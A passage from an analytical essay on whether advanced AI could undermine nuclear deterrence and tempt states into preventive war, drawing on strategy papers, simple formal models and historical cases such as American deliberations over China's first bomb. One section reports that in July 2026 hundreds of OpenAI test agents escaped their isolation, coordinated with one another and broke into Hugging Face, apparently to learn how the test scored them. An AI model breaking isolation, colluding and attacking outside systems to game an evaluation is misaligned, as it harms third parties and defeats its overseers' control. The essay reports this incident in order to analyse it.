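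Fearon's reply seems weakest on cyberattack. Air-gapping cannot protect everything, because a government has to send launch orders to its forces, and some of those orders travel by radio. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) note that nobody can hack American nuclear weapons directly, since the weapons are not on a network, but think advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit the orders. AI's ability to find software flaws has also improved quickly. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI could find vulnerabilities in early-warning systems. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack those systems outright, but could use such flaws to cause confusion or delay.

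A delay could be dangerous if missiles were already on their way. But it would not last, as Fearon says, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the commander opens it if Britain appears to have been destroyed. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, because a test that the defender noticed would look like the start of a war. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that AI can get into a technology company, but they are much weaker evidence that it could get into a launch system, which its owners have isolated and guard more closely than almost anything else.

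### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale offers a better argument against Fearon than most, because it doesn't require AI to discover anything very exotic. He thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has always been its price. His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to search the oceans, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival, without such good AI, would still be paying the old prices.

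His numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. His example of a defence worth building uses $100,000 interceptors, which would require a hundredfold cut.

The tenfold cut is uncertain. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay for materials, components, technicians and manufacturing engineers, which make up the remaining 31–51%, so their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects savings on the rest too, because the price of components also includes expensive engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite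 which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

However, the leading country might not need a favourable ratio. If AI had made it ten times richer than its rival, it could pay several times as much for each interceptor as its rival paid for each missile, and still win. As Fearon says, wealth alone doesn't protect anyone from nuclear weapons, but enough wealth might buy defences that do. The rival could still turn to decoys and to bombs that don't arrive by missile, and the leading country would have no way to test whether its defences worked.

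### If deterrence erodes only partly

AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed without making it safe. Winter-Levy describes a long-running debate about whether this would matter. Many academics think it wouldn't, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's warheads would devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

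*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a first strike that helps here. In simplified form, a strike is worthwhile only if

s × V > (1 − s) × D,

where s is the chance of disarming the rival, V is the value of succeeding and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. At a 50% chance of success, victory must be worth more than D. At 90% it need only be worth a ninth of D, and at 99% about a hundredth. So the last few percentage points matter a great deal, and without a test an attacker has no good way to know whether it has them. If D is the loss of most of a country's cities, few victories are worth even a hundredth of it.

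Fearon guesses that somewhat better odds of success would rarely tempt a leader into a planned attack. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. The countermeasures are also risky. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears for its command network may let lower-ranking officers launch its weapons. According to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close perceived gaps in their deterrents.

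A declining state has less reason to start a preventive war if AI would only weaken its deterrent than if AI would eliminate it. In the auction, its rival could bid a little higher and win some disputes it would previously have lost, but the declining state could still refuse demands that threatened its survival. Its prospects after the shift would be worse but still well above nothing, which usually leaves room for a bargain.

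### If the lead lasts for years

Fearon's reply relies on the defender having time to adapt. According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can respond. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the country plans to keep the class in service until late this century. OpenAI has described a scenario in which, by 2030, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Ten years at that rate would bring a century of ordinary progress, and the last of the twelve submarines would be out of date before its first deployment.

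The factor of ten is an assumption, not a forecast, and the same delays would affect the leading country. AI coding agents could speed up its research on sensors, but it would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, which rivals would probably notice. Winter-Levy is more concerned about improvements that outsiders can't see, such as software that suddenly gets much better at analyzing data American intelligence agencies already collect. Such software could make a rival's launchers easy to find without the rival knowing.

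The size of the lead matters as well as its length. IAPS points out that there is no finishing line at which a country one week ahead wins everything, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a small lead might grow. A lead that was both large and long would be the most serious problem for Fearon's argument, since ten years is enough to build factories and reorganise armies. But it would also give the rival years to see what was coming, and the rival might disperse its weapons or attack before the system was ready.

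### States without nuclear weapons, and threats below the nuclear level

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon's argument gives them little reassurance. He accepts that the first army to use AI well might take territory from such a country, as Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones, or marginal territory that a nuclear power would not risk a nuclear war to keep. He mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Still, he guesses that AI would help defenders more overall, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire that AI has made more accurate.

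Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that opponents soon respond to every battlefield advantage. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. He also thinks a victorious army would struggle to make the people it conquered obey. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted. This may not reassure a weak country much, since it could suffer greatly before its conqueror gave up. But a weak country is also in a poor position to start a war against an AI superpower, and is more likely to seek a powerful ally or its own nuclear weapons.

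The subnuclear dominance that Hendrycks et al. describe is harder to assess when the victim has nuclear weapons. A country whose power grid and banks had all been destroyed could threaten nuclear retaliation, so an attacker would be taking a great risk. It is less clear whether nuclear weapons would protect a country from a gradual loss of position. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it give up what it values most. That is good evidence that poor nuclear states can resist coercion, but China's leaders are very unlikely to want to follow North Korea's example.

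IAPS considers whether China would expect to be disempowered, by which it means either that the Communist Party loses power altogether or that China stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons are a good defence against an invasion that would remove the Party, but they do much less to keep a country a great power. The Soviet Union had thousands of them when it broke up in 1991. A government that feared losing its great-power status could therefore accept Fearon's whole argument and still see a reason to stop a rival's AI project, although it is hard to believe that many governments would risk nuclear war merely to keep that status.

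Mass manipulation could in principle bypass nuclear deterrence, because a state cannot deter an attack that its own leaders have been persuaded to welcome. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could do this, but he considers such an AI fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone. Weisiger thinks it might even strengthen resistance to a conqueror, because people would dismiss any message that suited the enemy as AI propaganda.

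### Could AI do anything?

Fearon calls one style of argument "Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. Each time he names a countermeasure, someone proposes a new AI capability that would defeat it. If he says a country could air-gap its launch systems to stop AI from taking them over, the reply is that perhaps AI could brainwash the people who run them. If he says a country could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling its bombs in, the reply is that perhaps AI could detect all smuggling.

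He argues that if AI might do anything that physics allows, there is no way to prepare for it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

Goldstein and Salib similarly criticize writers who assume "godlike" AIs, although they think underrating AI is an even more common mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives the condition for a nuclear first strike, then treats the AI race as a different case because it assumes that AGI would bring "absolute domination" and rule out a second strike. The mathematics may be sound, but it does not establish whether AGI would have these effects, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

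Fearon cannot rule out surprises, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors include "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons, and it would be odd if a superintelligence invented only things that people had already thought of. Fearon's list of countermeasures also comes from people who have never faced a superintelligence. It seems right to give unknown weapons some probability, perhaps a higher one if progress is very fast. But a leader who started a war on that basis would accept a serious risk of nuclear retaliation now to avoid a danger that nobody can describe. As Winter-Levy says, states know what nuclear war looks like but are much less sure how bad it would be if someone else won the AI race.

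## What leaders believe and what they can observe

Even if Fearon is right about the nuclear balance, a leader who disagrees with him could start a war. Leaders could also make the opposite mistake. They might do nothing when AI is about to make a rival dominant, because they think the idea is science fiction. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI is coming than on what decision-makers believe about it. Much of what they would need to know about a rival's AI is hidden from them.

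### How sure a leader has to be

The earlier condition for war treated the shift in power as certain. Suppose instead that the declining state's leader gives the rival's project a probability q of delivering the shift, and learns the answer only after one period, when it is too late to stop it. Fighting now is still worth p − c. If the leader waits, the state again gets at most the whole prize in the first period. What it gets afterwards depends on the project:

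- If the project works (probability q), the state gets max(0, p′ − c) in each later period, as before.
- If the project fails (probability 1 − q), the balance of power stays as it was, and the state can still get p − c by fighting.

So the leader attacks if

p − c > (1 − d) + d × [q × max(0, p′ − c) + (1 − q) × (p − c)].

In the third row of the earlier table, d = 0.9, p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and p′ = 0.05. Fighting is worth 0.30. Waiting is worth 0.10 in the first period, plus 0.27 if the project fails and nothing more if it works. If q is the probability that the project works, waiting is worth 0.37 − 0.27q on average, which is less than 0.30 when q is above about 0.26. Two leaders who read the same intelligence reports could therefore act differently, because one who gave the project a one in four chance of working would wait, while one who gave it a one in three chance would attack.

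The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Attack pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| War costs 0.30 | 0.44 |
| War costs 0.45 | Never |
| The shift is much faster (d = 0.99) | 0.02 |
| If the project fails, the state keeps half the prize | 0.56 |
| The rival offers only half the prize in the first period | 0.07 |

The 0.26 figure is therefore not an estimate for the United States or China. The last row is worrying, because a rival that thought its own project was harmless or unlikely to work would see no reason to offer large concessions. The row for a costly war is more reassuring, because beliefs about AI matter only if war looks survivable.

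The estimate q also combines the probabilities that the rival builds the system, that the system brings military power, and that the rival is willing to use that power. A leader who gave each of these even odds, and thought them independent, would put q at one in eight. So a leader can be quite worried about AI and still have a q well below the threshold.

The most important limit is the assumption that the leader learns nothing until it is too late. If a clear warning were sure to come while an attack could still work, waiting would be worth 0.37 whatever q was, and nobody would attack on suspicion alone. If the warning comes only with probability w, the leader attacks if q × (1 − w), the chance that the rival succeeds without a timely warning, is above 0.26. Even a leader certain that the project would work would wait if there was a three in four chance of being warned in time. This makes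 the generous assumptions that warnings are never false and that a late attack works as well as an early one.

In most models of commitment problems, states know what power shifts are coming. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that must estimate those shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This is somewhat encouraging, although an intelligence explosion would break with past trends. Leaders who extrapolated from those trends would underestimate it until it had begun, and might then have to revise their views very quickly.

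### Hidden programmes

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examined what happens when a state can hide its military investments. They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from investments of this kind, which a state chooses to make, and not from economic growth that happens anyway. If rivals can see the investment, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from making it. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret, before its rivals can stop it. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is making the investment.

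AI only partly fits this account. A government can choose whether to fund a military AI project, but AI is also a source of ordinary economic growth. It is much harder to make a country give up a technology that its companies sell to hospitals and banks than to deter it from building a bomb.

The more a state expects to gain from a secret project, the better an observer's intelligence must be to deter it. As a rough calculation, suppose that the state gains G if it finishes the project in secret and loses L if it is caught and attacked. The project is a bad bet only if the chance of being caught exceeds G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, that chance must be above 50%. If the gain is four times the loss, it must be above 80%. People who believe that superintelligence would bring world dominance think the gain is enormous, so on their own view deterrence requires very good intelligence.

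Whether weak intelligence leads to a mistaken war depends on what leaders believed before they looked. Suppose a leader thinks there are even odds that a rival is hiding a project that will deliver the shift. The leader's spies, who would find such a project half the time, search and find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the leader should now put the chance at one in three. That is still above the 0.26 threshold for attacking, so the country attacks a rival that may have been hiding nothing. If the spies would have found the project 80% of the time, the same empty search would lower the chance to one in six, and the country would not attack. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, is a real case of leaders remaining suspicious despite a lack of evidence.

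If the leader had started by putting the chance at one in ten, they would not have gone to war even with the weaker spies. Poor intelligence can do little to alarm a government that isn't already worried. The danger for that government is that a real project takes it by surprise.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds time to the problem by modelling one state that works on nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Unless the two make a deal, the observer waits and attacks when success seems imminent. Much depends on when the programme happens to advance and when the observer finds out. If the observer finds out too late, the weapon takes it by surprise. If it wrongly thinks success is close, there may be a crisis or a mistaken war. The paper's review of the historical evidence found that a programme's progress,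 and intelligence estimates of it, explained how most confrontations between a would-be nuclear state and a possible attacker developed and ended.

Bas and Coe prove that in their model, once the weapon exists, the observer always offers terms that the new nuclear state accepts, so the danger of war is over. Any attack therefore has to come before the weapon is finished, and the observer has little reason to launch it much earlier than necessary.

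They also found that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, can encourage a state to pursue nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that an observer with good intelligence can wait before attacking, which makes the early stages of a programme safer for the state running it. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* draws the practical lesson that a measure which discourages one country may encourage another. Better intelligence about AI projects could likewise prevent mistaken attacks while making more countries willing to start one.

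In a related paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that the two sides are most likely to agree either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the observer believes it is close to success. Early deals rest on the threat of sanctions, while late ones rest on the threat of immediate conflict, yet must also offer more to the state that gives up its programme. So a state that expects a generous offer later will refuse a modest one now. If AI followed the same pattern, years of failed talks would be poor evidence that no deal was possible, but the deal might come only when both sides were close to war.

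### What outsiders can see of an AI project

A government watching a nuclear programme can look for enrichment plants, and a test explosion is hard to hide. It can watch parts of an AI project too. Brundage thinks companies and countries can already make informed estimates of each other's compute, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and large data centres use a lot of power. But a country can run a data centre abroad, and outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. A project with better algorithms can also do more with the same chips.

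AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, gives examples of how a government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or their spies might miss a powerful new model architecture and let China reach superintelligence unopposed. Something like the second mistake has already happened on a small scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The surprise was commercial, but anyone who had judged the company by counting its chips would have underestimated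 it.

Examining the models directly would give leaders only limited help in judging the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues say assessments of AI's abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, and they expect governments to disagree about how the same systems affect that balance. Each side might then go to war expecting to win, or one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

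The strongest models may also stay inside the organisations that made them. Brundage noted in 2025 that companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a model before releasing it, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. His concern was safety, but faster release also meant that foreign governments could see what a company had built quite soon after it was built. Faster release depends on companies competing for customers. A military project has no customers, and a company whose best model was speeding up its own research might prefer to keep it.

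The last steps toward transformative AI could be the hardest to observe. If AI systems take over most AI research, a project might go from worrying to decisive faster than a government can agree on what its spies have found. AI Frontiers doubts that espionage could keep up with a takeoff that lasted days or hours. It also describes a spiral in which each side reasons that being seen as close to superintelligence would provoke its rival to attack, so it should attack first. Each side would then have a preemptive motive for war as well as a preventive one.

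A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress, or to spread false reports that it is struggling. Its rival will expect this and may discount reassuring evidence even when it is true. Spying poses a problem too, because a spy who checks how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the methods for building it.

Together, these problems make the watch-and-wait strategy in Bas and Coe's model much riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons. An observer that can't recognise the final stage must either attack too early or risk being too late. A government that expects no warning has a low w, which in the earlier example leaves q as the main restraint on attacking.

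However, China, the country most likely to fear falling behind, may be fairly well informed about its rival's projects, and better informed than the United States is about China's. American laboratories lead in AI, and AI Frontiers describes their security as shockingly lax, while Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. If American laboratories become more secure, as many people want for good reasons, China will have less warning and perhaps more reason to act on suspicion. Many Chinese firms release their models openly, which gives the United States some information, but only what those firms choose to publish.

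### Is speed or ambiguity the danger?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", in which governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which a state that builds up its forces for defence alarms its neighbours, who can't tell defence from preparation for attack and so assume the worst. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps would rather get through the equivalent period in AI quickly. She also expects AGI, once it arrives, to help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, which might prevent some misunderstandings.

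Brundage thinks the speed itself is the problem. The superpowers had many years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, along with the diplomacy and military contacts that made them useful. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. If a government believed that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, he argues, the urge to strike first could become overwhelming, even if its information was incomplete. He calls this a preemptive war, although what he describes is mostly preventive.

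Their disagreement depends partly on arithmetic. If the ambiguous period lasts twenty years and carries a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 33%. If faster progress shortens the period to five years and the yearly risk stays the same, the total falls to about 10%. But if the yearly risk rises to 8%, the total is about 34%. Faster progress lowers the total risk only if it shortens the period proportionally more than it raises the yearly risk. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model partly supports Brundage, since the much faster shift lowered the threshold for attack from 0.26 to 0.02.

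Kreps's case also depends on moderate transparency. She assumes that the main governments and companies can see one another's test results, training scale and similar signals. She recognises that this may be hard to achieve, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could end up worse off, and China might decide that secrecy gave it an advantage. Her argument supports openness more strongly than it supports speed. Fast, open development may well be safer than slow, secret development, but a race gives both sides reasons to be fast and secret, which neither Kreps nor Brundage wants.

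Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage's forecast for 2027 is even roughly right, there is no long ambiguous period left to shorten.

Mueller is less worried than either of them. Leaders tend to avoid wars they know to be very risky, and deterrence has usually worked, so he sees no clear reason why it should work less well for AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. But he adds that major wars often begin when clever, reasonably well-informed leaders make poor decisions. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they thought their position would only get worse, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would think the same.

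### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

No public source reports how likely either government thinks transformative AI is, and much of the evidence about their beliefs is second-hand. American leaders do talk as though the stakes were high. Besides Trump's remark about winning AI, Rendall and colleagues quote him as insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others". They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who called in August 2026 for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals".

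American policy fits this talk less well. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and his co-authors take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that firmly believed the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the others would not normally let its main rival buy the hardware. Many people who talk of winning may mean little more than having the biggest companies and the strongest economy.

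Rendall and his co-authors also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence of it and no experience with it. This is a judgement and doesn't come from a survey of officials. If they are right, disbelief is currently helping to keep the peace, but it also leaves governments less prepared for AI that escapes human control.

That kind of peace could end suddenly. A government that had put q at 2% for years might raise it to 50% after one intelligence report, with no agreed way to judge whether the report was right. It would also have done little of the planning and diplomacy that could give it alternatives to attacking.

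The evidence about China mostly concerns what it isn't doing. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that it is racing because it doesn't obviously talk or act that way in public, and because they don't see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in loose regulation and know more about AI than the officials they lobby. The major American laboratories openly say that their goal is AGI or superintelligence, while Chinese ones, according to AI Frontiers, talk about national leadership in AI by 2030.

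Rendall and his co-authors also cite some evidence that China may be seeking superintelligence, an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". A country racing in secret would look much like one that wasn't racing. Public silence should lower the estimated probability that China is seeking superintelligence, but not to zero.

Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower". Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting that China could copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. An attack on American AI would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy the research that China hoped to copy, and Chinese agencies would focus on espionage instead. Mueller does not claim to know that this is Chinese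 policy, though it is consistent with what China does in public. The strategy depends on having time to catch up, so it would look reckless if Chinese leaders came to think that a lead of a few months would be permanent.

Leaders' beliefs about the dangers of AI matter as well as their beliefs about its power. In *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, each country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks such as an AI that nobody can control. A leader who thought both were large would have less reason to race than one who saw only the benefit, but might have more reason to attack a rival that kept racing, since the rival's success would be frightening even if its intentions were good.

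### Exercises and the problem of blame

Since no government has faced such a crisis, researchers have tried to simulate one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in RAND's Day After AGI series. In each run, participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They discussed what the attack meant for national security, considered courses of action and agreed on a recommendation to the president.

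The responses the participants favoured if China had launched the attack were incompatible with those they favoured if terrorists or a rogue AI had done it, so they wanted above all to find out quickly who was responsible. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate for such an attack. If a rogue AI was to blame, they feared it might have spread through so many systems that no effective response was possible.

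An exercise like this shows how people reason about a situation they are given. It does not predict what a real president would do, and four runs of one scenario are too few to establish how often a crisis would end in war. The players also knew that nobody would die if they chose badly. The finding about blame is still useful because it doesn't depend on which option the players preferred. If the right response to China is the wrong response to a runaway AI, then blaming China for the AI's actions could start a war with a country that had done nothing.

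This has become easier to imagine since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported the same month that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them.

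To a victim, several hundred intruders working together could easily look like a foreign intelligence service. This is an inference, since METR studied how the agents behaved, not how a foreign government would have interpreted the attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, even OpenAI wouldn't have known for about a week that its agents were responsible. Once the company explained, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident. Those who already expected American sabotage would probably have found that hard to accept.

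## What past preventive attacks and decisions not to attack show

Governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival before it acquired a powerful new technology. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for AI, because leaders expected them to change the balance of power and several could have struck first. Some did, while others considered attacking but decided against it, including the United States twice and the Soviet Union once.

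### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its generals knew that this would not last. In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer warned the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic bombs within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how such fears led some officers and officials to favour attacking first.

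General Orvil Anderson offered the boldest justification in an official report on the bombing of Japan, of which he was the main author. He argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be self-defence. Under a definition this loose, a government could call a rival's building of a data centre an act of war.

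The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini went nearly as far in December 1947, when it told the government that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence and that the country had to be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for President Truman and agreed that he should consider the change, but left the decision to him.

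The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann held similar views. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell argued that the West should use its nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and should be willing to fight if it refused. He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted a war or only a threat that would make one unnecessary, though he accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Life magazine's obituary of von Neumann attributed to him the remark that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. He described himself as violently anti-communist, which may explain the remark better than his role as a founder of game theory, although people sometimes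 cite it as proof that game theory recommends preventive war.

The military case for an attack was weak even during the American nuclear monopoly. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. *NSC 68* (1950), the secret National Security Council paper that shaped American strategy in the early Cold War, considered war as an option and advised against it for much the same reasons. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

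Some officials kept pressing for preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

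President Eisenhower rejected preventive war in public, whatever his private doubts in 1953. He called it "an impossibility today" at a press conference in August 1954, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. He took the term to mean a quick police action to avoid a later cataclysm, and he reasoned that a war that left several cities in ruins would itself be a cataclysm.

The Soviet Union went on to build a huge arsenal but never fought a nuclear war with the United States. The refusal to attack therefore looks wise in hindsight, though it may have been a hard decision. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review of his work, the historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe.

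### China's first bomb

The American debate about whether to attack China's nuclear facilities is better documented. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) reconstructs it from declassified papers. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. The director of the arms control agency recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities.

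Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China, would join an attack or at least tolerate one. The Joint Chiefs also thought Soviet help would make a large difference. In April 1963 they sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, ranging from propaganda to using a tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, their hawkish acting chairman, nevertheless called overt force unrealistic. China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it (a commitment problem), and the United States would risk retaliation if it acted alone. That July an American envoy raised the subject in Moscow, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because those without them shouted the loudest.

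Planning continued without the Soviets. Taiwan's security chief proposed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked whether the Chinese wouldn't shoot down the planes. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba two years earlier. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December 1963. The plan required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

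Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to work out in detail whether attacking China's nuclear programme was worth it. In a 1963 study, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States would be to Chinese ones. In a second study, in April 1964, he judged that an attack would remove one reason for India and perhaps Japan to build their own bombs. But the United States might not have found all the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and by then China would probably have rebuilt it underground.

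On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test its bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. Johnson agreed the same day but left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting. He was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. Ten days later Bundy, the national security adviser, again approached the Soviet ambassador, who showed no interest in joint action. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

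The test also showed how little the Americans had known. The CIA had expected a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but the bomb used enriched uranium. Robert Johnson, relying on the same poor intelligence, had described the enrichment plant at Lanzhou as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, although it had produced uranium suitable for a bomb by mid-January. A raid on Baotou alone would have risked a war and left Lanzhou standing. On 15 October, the day before the test, CIA scientists said that a test could come at any time but predicted one within six to eight months.

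China became a cautious nuclear power, much as Robert Johnson had expected. Burr and Richelson think China's nuclear test may even have sped up its reconciliation with the United States. George Rathjens, an arms control official, had complained that Johnson gave too little weight to the effect on other countries, and that fear partly came true when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. But it isn't clear that delaying China's program by four or five years would have stopped India.

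Kennedy saw China's nuclear programme as intolerable, but President Johnson thought it could be tolerated. Kennedy had called for action before anyone had properly studied what a Chinese bomb would mean. Johnson had summaries of the later analysis available, though we don't know how closely he read them, and he was far more anxious to avoid a war with China. Burr and Richelson don't claim to know what Kennedy would have done if he had lived.

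### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years after refusing to help the Americans, the Soviet Union itself threatened to attack China's nuclear programme. Soviet and Chinese forces had been fighting on the border since March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack.

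It is also hard to say who wanted the Soviet Union to attack China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had urged a massive nuclear attack and that other officials had resisted. This is one man's account, written after he defected. China's army and population meant that a war could have been very long, China had already tested a hydrogen bomb, and the United States gave no encouragement. Any of these could have been enough to stop an attack.

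In October China opened talks with the Soviet Union about the border, perhaps partly because of the threat. But the threat also helped push China towards the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. A country that threatens a rival's AI project could similarly give that rival a powerful ally.

The episode fits badly with Bas and Coe's model, in which the danger of attack ends once the weapon exists. China had tested its first bomb almost five years earlier, but its arsenal was small and might not have survived a Soviet first strike. The equivalent for AI would be a period when a country has a very capable system but has not yet used it to build a secure military position. A rival could still be tempted to attack during that period, perhaps more than before the system existed.

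### Iraq and Syria

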